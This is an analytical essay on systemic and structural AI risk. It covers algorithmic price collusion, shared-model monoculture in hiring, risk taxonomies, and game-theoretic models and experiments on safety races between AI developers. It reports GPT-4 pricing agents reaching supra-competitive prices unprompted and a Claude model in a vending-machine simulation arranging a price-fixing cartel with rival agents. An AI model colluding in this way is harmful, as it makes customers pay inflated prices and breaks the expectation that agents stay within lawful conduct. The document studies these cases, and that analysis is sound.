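It is less certain that pricing programs learn to avoid competing in real markets than in simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had learned to avoid competing. But the researchers could not see which stations had adopted it, and inferred this from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

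In work on how AI design affects pricing, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that pricing programs which learned only from the prices they had charged ended up with high prices. Programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive prices. This suggests a technical remedy, but firms have little reason to adopt it, because the high prices are profitable and their customers bear the cost.

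Language models need much less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents based on GPT-4 that set prices in a similar market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. A company could therefore raise prices this way without meaning to, and a regulator who read the agents' instructions might find nothing wrong.

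In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported more blatant collusion in a simulation where several models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, wrote to its competitors and arranged for them to fix prices. This is weaker evidence that sound components can cause harm together, because proposing a cartel is a fault in one model, and its developer could train it not to. In the earlier experiments, each program's behavior looks acceptable when examined alone.

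Interactions between AI agents can cause problems beyond prices. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple social network populated only by AI agents developed mutually hostile echo chambers. The network had no recommendation algorithm, which people usually blame for such divisions.

### One model, many employers

Systems can also fail together without ever reacting to one another. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each of which uses software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is

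0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it judges the applicant in the same way each time, the chance is one in ten.

Among 100,000 good applicants, there will be 50,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. With independent errors, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but only one is rejected everywhere. If the employers share a model, the same 10,000 people are rejected everywhere and the other 90,000 are never wrongly rejected. An employer who checks its own records will find a 10% error rate in both cases, so it can't detect the difference.

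Researchers call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. It need not be complete to do damage. Suppose that the five tools share an error pattern in a fraction r of cases and otherwise err independently. The chance of being shut out everywhere is then

0.1r + 0.00001(1 − r).

If r is only one tenth, this comes to about one in 100, a thousand times the risk with independent errors.

Buying models from different suppliers may therefore help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies.

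Making the shared model more accurate is also a poor substitute for using a variety of models. If its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, it still shuts out one good applicant in twenty. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in commercial systems for text, images and speech. Every system on the market failed on some of the same inputs, and improving individual systems rarely made these shared failures less common.

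Monoculture does not always count as structural under the counterfactual test. If one of the five employers switches to a tool with independent errors, the number of good applicants rejected by all five falls from 10,000 to 1,000. One actor's change removes nine-tenths of that harm, so the harm is systemic in origin but not very structural. However, the employer would have to know and care about the problem, and switching would not lower its own error rate.

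### Where taxonomies put these risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Where the source gives enough information, it classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The March 2026 version attributes 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional outcomes account for 35% each, and the rest are unclear.

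This coding works well for accidents and misuse, but it doesn't record how many systems it took to produce a harm, or whether repairing one of them would have prevented it. The flash crash, if trading programs count as AI, would be coded as an unintentional harm caused by AI after deployment. A chatbot's wrong answer to one patient's question about a dose would get the same three codes, and the five employers' shared model probably would too.

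The pricing programs are also hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. The repository counts an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The firms were pursuing profit and presumably expected some, but they may not have expected their programs to stop competing.

A further 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their cause. Some of these arise from interaction between people and AI, but the label also covers cases where the source was ambiguous or didn't specify a cause, so the figure is not an estimate of how common interaction risks are. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI is a simplification, and that the database does not capture how risks affect one another.

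Their other classification, by type of harm, does better. Its 24 subdomains include one for competitive dynamics and one for multi-agent risks, such as collusion and cascading failures. Only 7% of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, though this measures how much attention the risks have received rather than how likely they are. Monoculture still has no obvious place. "Multi-agent" fits badly because the employers' copies of the model never interact, and "unfair discrimination" would apply equally well to the rejections if the errors were independent.

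### Failure without competition

Systemic failures can occur without competition. Suppose a single public health service owns every hospital in a country and is run solely for its patients' benefit. If it uses one model everywhere to rank referral letters, a patient misjudged at one hospital will be misjudged at all of them, so a second opinion won't help. If each ambulance also has a program that chooses the emptiest hospital, all the ambulances may drive to the same one, fill it, and then switch together to the next, even though each program's choice was sensible given the information it had.

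This health service already wants the right outcome, so new incentives would not help. It needs to discover the problem and then change the design, for example by using several different models, reserving a bed before an ambulance sets off, or testing the programs together as well as separately. Discovering the problem would not be enough for the boat owners who overfish, because they would still have an incentive to do it.

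The two kinds of problem can occur together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can judge the applicants itself or use a ranking algorithm that is more accurate but available to both firms. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if both relied on their own judgement. Telling the firms this would not be enough to end their shared use of the algorithm, because neither could gain by giving it up alone.

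## Collective action problems between AI developers

Two firms that use the same hiring algorithm are in a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective action problem, if both would hire better people if neither used it. Many people believe that AI developers are in one too, because a developer that skimps on safety can release its product sooner and take business from the others. If so, trusting one another will not help them, and they need somebody to enforce a rule. But a race can also have a different structure, in which each developer would prefer to be careful if it were confident that the others would be. Formal models of the AI race reach different conclusions about which structure it has because they differ in a handful of assumptions.

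### Harm to outsiders and harm to one another

A developer can harm outsiders even if it has no competitors. Suppose a monopolist could run a safety test that costs 10 and prevents accidents that would cost 30. If the firm would bear only 4 of that 30, through compensation and lost reputation, it will skip the test. An agreement between developers can't solve this problem because there is only one developer, but a law that made the firm pay for all the damage would lead it to run the test.

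*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, separates the externality problem from the effect of competition. A company that is certain to be first will invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make it worthwhile, which may be too little because of the externality. A company with close rivals will invest even less, because speed is worth more to it.

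Some collective action problems among firms are good for everyone else. In a price war, the firms would all earn more if they kept prices up, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. A race to the bottom on safety harms outsiders. Like the five software firms' short tests, though, it is a collective action problem for the developers only if it harms them too.

Game theorists call a situation Deadlock when developers are better off if they all race than if they are all careful. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players faced a dilemma only when the risk they bore themselves exceeded about 13%. Even developers who want an agreement on safety will aim for the level of safety that suits them, which may be lower than the public would choose.

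### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers each earn 60 if both are careful. A developer that is fast while its rival is careful takes 20 from the rival. If either is fast, the resulting accidents damage trust in the whole industry and cost each developer 10. In each cell below, Firm 1's payoff comes first.

| Accidents cost each firm 10 | Firm 2 careful | Firm 2 fast |
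|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Firm 1 fast** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Firm 1 earns more by being fast whatever Firm 2 does. It earns 70 instead of 60 if Firm 2 is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if Firm 2 is fast. The same is true for Firm 2, so both firms choose to be fast and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had been careful.

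Now suppose that the accidents are worse and cost each firm 30, while everything else stays the same.

| Accidents cost each firm 30 | Firm 2 careful | Firm 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Firm 1 fast** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Firm 1 now does best by being careful if Firm 2 is careful, but still does best by being fast if Firm 2 is fast. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms are careful and a worse one in which both are fast.

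Trust is enough to solve the assurance game. Let p be the probability Firm 1 assigns to Firm 2 being careful. Firm 1 then expects 60p + 10(1 − p) from being careful and 50p + 30(1 − p) from being fast, so it will be careful if p is above two thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to be careful will still be fast. The remedy is information about what the other firm is doing, which inspections could provide, and no punishment is needed.

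In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm will be fast even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, because being fast brings 70 and being careful brings 60. It needs an outside penalty to make it choose care. A fine of more than 20 for being fast would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine of 15 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, since being fast would be worse than being careful against a careful rival (55 rather than 60) but still better against a fast one. If an inspector catches only half of all violations, the fines have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

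*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in games like these, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two tables suggest that this division is too simple, because they describe the same race but differ in how much harm accidents cause.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues generalize this reasoning. Let a be a developer's payoff when both cooperate by developing responsibly, b its payoff when it cooperates and the other does not, c its payoff when only the other cooperates, and d its payoff when neither does. A developer should cooperate if

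pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of the five quantities in this inequality gives a factor that makes cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each developer is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
- **Shared upside:** both gain more from cooperating (a higher a).
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses less if it cooperates and the other does not (a higher b).
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation (a lower c).
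- **Shared downside:** both do worse if neither cooperates (a lower d).

In the assurance game above, a is 60, b is 10, c is 50 and d is 30. Improving any one of these payoffs by 10 in the direction listed reduces the trust a firm needs to cooperate from 67% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a, so a firm that fully trusts its rival will still exploit it unless somebody raises the shared upside or lowers the advantage. Askell and colleagues note that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt (an assurance game), but not the reverse.

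One measure can affect several factors. Liability for accidents makes cutting corners less profitable, whether one developer does it or all of them do. Customers who pay more for safe products increase the benefit developers share when all are careful, and also protect a careful developer whose rivals are careless. A close race increases the advantage of exploiting a careful rival, and because each developer knows this, it has less reason to trust the others. Visibly trusting a rival tends to encourage trust in return, and distrust spreads in the same way.

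Other industries have tried to cooperate on safety without waiting for governments. The American nuclear industry has an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. That explanation would make sense if these industries face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game.

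The paper acknowledges some limits. It divides conduct into cooperation and defection, but in practice a company can invest more or less in safety, and may invest too little without realizing it. It also assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. In many markets, latecomers do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, which gives companies much less reason to hurry.

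### Teams that choose how safe to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale. Their model works as follows:

- n teams compete to build a very powerful AI.
- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
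- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

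The larger µ is, the more teams differ in capability and the less often skimping on safety changes who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so one can look for an equilibrium in which all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

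1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because it overtakes any leader that was ahead by less than ε.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected benefit of the cut is ε × se/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected cost of the cut is ε/n.

In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

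s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If one team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75 to the team, so it would gain about 0.005. It would also lose 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no incentive to make the cut.

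This is a collective action problem for the teams themselves. If both chose complete safety, each would expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects 0.375, and neither is more likely to win. The model leaves out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in the example. A weak team takes large risks because it is unlikely to win, so its lack of safety seldom harms it. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

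If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on how far the leader is ahead. Call the lead Δ. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and this isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is big enough. In the example the average chance of disaster is about 52%. The same formulas give these results for two and five teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 throughout:

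| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The model also shows why the number of competitors affects whether a risk is structural. Suppose no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, and one team chooses complete safety while the others keep to their equilibrium choice. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 25% to about 16%. With five, it falls only from 70% to 69.4%, because the careful team wins less than 1% of the time.

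Reducing enmity works much better. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams with no information choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls from 70% to 40%. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports, as a surprising result, that information is dangerous. In every version of its model, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, and with both the enmity between them (e) and the importance of capability relative to safety (µ) set at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second. Outside the model, teams that hide their progress will also find it harder to reach an agreement.

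These percentages are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 is extreme, since few people would consider a rival's successful AI as bad as a disaster. The teams also cannot opt out of the race.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

It seems natural that a bad enough catastrophe would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it is not, and S the follower's share of the prize. The leader expects

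L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a follower dies in the same catastrophe as a leader. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π),

and D does not appear in this condition at all.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player then prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. If AGI is worth 30, for example, the expected payoff is −6 for leading and −20 for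 following.

If the catastrophe is twice as bad, these payoffs fall to −26 and −40, but leading is still better by 14. The lower threshold stays at 12.5 while the upper one rises from 37.5 to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains. The harm from war is therefore a reason not to strike and does not cancel out of the decision. In his AGI race, holding back offers no protection.

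Players who think they are safer than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player expects its own AGI to be 80% safe and its rival's to be only 70% safe, deploying first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the player's loss from a catastrophe, D, is 100, this reduction is worth 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. Because this motive grows with D, the players most worried about catastrophe may hurry the most.

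Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. This seems too strong even within his model. Although the size of the catastrophe cancels out, its probability still matters because an unsafe AGI brings the leader no prize. If a disaster convinced players that AGI was only 40% likely to be safe, the lower threshold would double from 12.5 to 25.

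### Liability and prize-sharing in Tan's model

Tan's first remedy is to make the leader, but not the follower, pay a liability, so that the loss no longer cancels out. In the example, a liability of 100 would raise the lower threshold to 37.5 and close the suicide region, because players would no longer deploy at an expected loss to themselves. Tan proposes a liability of 2D, or 200 in the example, because a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth 62.5.

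Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. Nor could anybody collect it afterwards. He therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His equation doesn't quite match this proposal, because in it the developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always meant forfeiting the money, the deposit could be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 40 would have the same effect as a one-in-five chance of losing 200.

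The other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share raises the lower threshold to 62.5, the planner's level. At 50%, nobody wants to go first, since a follower would receive half the prize without paying for deployment. That could prevent deployment even when AGI is safe enough to be worth having, though Tan argues that too much delay is better than too little.

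Liability and sharing the prize change different parts of the payoff. A player may still accept a large liability to gain total dominance, while sharing the prize makes dominance less valuable. But sharing only helps if players believe the winner will do it, and a winner with total dominance could refuse.

### A shared loss that makes restraint stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND reached nearly the opposite conclusion about large catastrophes. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country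 accelerates, both suffer a loss k.

A country that accelerates against a slower rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prizes. If this gain is larger than k, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If k is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which restraint by both countries is also an equilibrium.

The tables of careful and fast firms above follow this model, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. A shared loss of 10 is too small to deter anyone, but a loss of 30 makes mutual restraint stable. Combining this model with the inequality of Askell and colleagues implies that, once the shared loss k exceeds 20, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above 20/k. The trust required is 67% for a loss of 30 but only 20% for a loss of 100, so a worse catastrophe makes cooperation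 easier in this model.

In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. This makes cooperation possible even when the shared loss is too small to deter acceleration in a single round. Suppose the loss is 10, the countries keep to whatever pace they chose at the start, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Mutual restraint is stable if a careful country earns at least 1.1 more per round from ordinary progress than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both sides believe that AGI is close.

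A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result in terms of probability. Its model gives both sides nothing if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Building alone is attractive only while the probability of losing control is below

W/(W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is below a certain threshold, and a stag hunt when it is above. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. A commenter objected that leaders may value victory far more than these examples assume, for instance because they hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. That would raise the threshold, so the race could be a prisoner's dilemma even at a high risk of disaster.

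### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes his difference from the RAND model to timing. In his reading, Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race, when players can still choose whether to join, while he describes a race already under way, in which a player must assume that its rival will accelerate.

The shared loss also cancels out in the RAND model if the rival accelerates. The country then suffers the loss whatever it does, and its payoff is 20 higher if it accelerates too, however large the loss is. In both models, therefore, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race, but the models differ on whether that is certain.

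Tan compares leading only with following, so his model has no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys. Suppose both players receive zero in that case and AGI is worth 30, as before. Deploying alone still brings −6, and waiting while the other deploys brings −20. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −13. These payoffs form an assurance game, in which a player should wait if it thinks the probability that its rival will wait is above 54%. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe lowers this threshold to 21%, so a worse catastrophe makes the players easier to stop. Once the model includes the option for both to wait, the suicide region becomes the range in which trust would be enough to stop them.

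Two developers that are already racing can both stop, but each has to be able to see that the other has done so. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the LessWrong post quotes as an opponent, thinks any agreement would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break out and race ahead. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, since a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end, he fears that a player who saw its rival about to deploy would rush out its own unsafe system. Abraham and colleagues put more hope in verification, because in all their games a country accelerates if it believes its rival will.

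Winner-takes-all payoffs matter in both models. In the RAND example, the gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 5 when the second country's payoff rises from 20 to 80. A shared loss of 10 is then enough to make restraint stable, so sharing the prize works there as well. But an enormous prize does not by itself make a race a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and still concludes that states face a trust dilemma, because states that put survival first have more to fear from the race than from an agreement to stop. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that each sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

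The models also assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the RAND model, the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country gains no safety by holding back while its rival races. If a second accelerating country added more than 20 to each side's loss in the example, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. The added loss might be that large if the loser's AI could also escape control, but it would not be if the first superintelligence could prevent all others, as the LessWrong post assumes.

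Real competitors are also less alike than the players in most of these models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether the leading country keeps to a joint moratorium depends partly on how far ahead it is. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of disaster and that losing is worth nothing. If breaking the moratorium would raise the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 86%, the leader keeps to it as long as a disaster would be at least 0.9 times as bad as winning is good. In an even race, where breaking it would raise a country's chance from 50% to 73%, a disaster has to be about 2.2 times as bad as winning is good.

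Disagreement about the risk could be harder to overcome. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same estimate of it. Suppose instead that two developers agree that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%. By the formula in the LessWrong post, the worried developer is in a stag hunt and would stop if it could trust the other to stop. The confident one is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if it knew the other had stopped. Inspections would only confirm the worried developer's fear that the other is racing. To get the confident developer to stop, the worried one would have to change its estimate of the risk or make racing less attractive.

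## Evidence that competition weakens safety, and evidence that it does not

The formal models assume that moving faster reduces safety and that being first brings an advantage, so it is not surprising that they predict carelessness. There is little evidence so far on whether people really take more risks when they have a rival, or whether AI companies have done so. It consists of one experiment with human players, a version of it with language models as players, and the published policies and conduct of a few companies.

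### A race game with human players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the human experiment, which they reported in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against another participant's. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

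- A Safe move took a company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps.
- Each player earned 1 point if both played Safe and 2 points if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.
- Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
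- A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of that player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In the group with a 60% maximum risk, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round and faced no risk.

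The rules imply the following expected earnings for players who make the same move in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

The game is a Deadlock when the maximum is 10% and an assurance game when it is 60% or 90%, though at 90% Unsafe is only slightly better than Safe as a reply to Unsafe. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum were between about 13% and 51%, and no group had a maximum in that range.

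Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes caution less rewarding. A player whose rival always plays Safe can finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize by playing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum risk, that one move carries a less than 7% risk of a setback. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium, even in the 90% group. A better strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that this was the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was 90%.

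### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly recorded two main predictions. They expected people facing a 90% maximum to play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

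The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not playing as their original model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference. However, the researchers ran the three groups one after another over 13 months, and the participants differed between groups. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer significant in regressions controlling for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

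So people changed how they played very little when the danger to themselves rose sharply. This fits poorly with any theory in which players carefully weigh expected payoffs, including the researchers' own evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play rates of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups. To fit the model to the data, the researchers had to weaken the influence of payoffs until strategies spread largely at random.

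### Reactions to the rival

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe move. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Players who began with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play Unsafe later.

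People may have been responding to a rival's recklessness, but the pattern could also arise if some pairs contained two impatient people, whose Unsafe moves would follow one another even if neither was reacting. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither analysis can show cause and effect, as the researchers acknowledge, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

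The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. When the analysis allowed the effect of position to depend on the previous moves, the expected pattern appeared after both players had just played Safe, with the one who was behind more likely to switch to Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was the reverse.

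### What the experiment never varied

The main limitation is that everybody raced a rival to develop a technology, for a prize that depended on finishing first, so the experiment can't measure how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. An Unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one whatever the rival did, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group who played alone with the same moves, payoffs and risk. Fernández Domingos and Han list the constant competition among their study's limitations, but they still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. They may be right, but support for that conclusion comes from theory rather than from this experiment.

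A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who feared one could avoid it by choosing to lose. In Tan's model and the RAND model, by contrast, the slower competitor suffers the same catastrophe as the faster one. The game had no bystanders either, so it can't show whether people take more care when strangers would bear the harm.

In another respect, the game probably encouraged caution more than the real race does, because players saw exactly what their rivals had done after every round. An AI developer usually has to guess how carefully a competitor tests its models, and in an assurance game that uncertainty can be enough to make it hurry.

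### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the race. The team recruited no new human players but reanalysed the original human data. It got almost identical results, which confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent replication.

The seven models in the main comparison, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and the three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. The human average was 56%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%, but it didn't respond to events as people did. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a human's next move, but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.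 Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is much closer to the choices with the highest expected earnings than the human players came.

Two of the models also played in races with three, four and five companies. If more competition meant less safety, Unsafe play should rise with the number of companies. It did not rise steadily for either model: GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of competition.

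Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Unsafe play was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the risk-loving executive than with the cautious one, depending on the model. If companies delegate such decisions to AI agents, their instructions to the agents may matter more than their rivals' behavior.

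It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also shifted when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters, and the size of the shift depended on which letter meant Safe. A model that plays Unsafe in this game may be responding to the wording rather than to competition, so these results are poor evidence about how companies behave.

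### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Companies' own policies are more direct evidence, though companies write them partly for show. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this addition.

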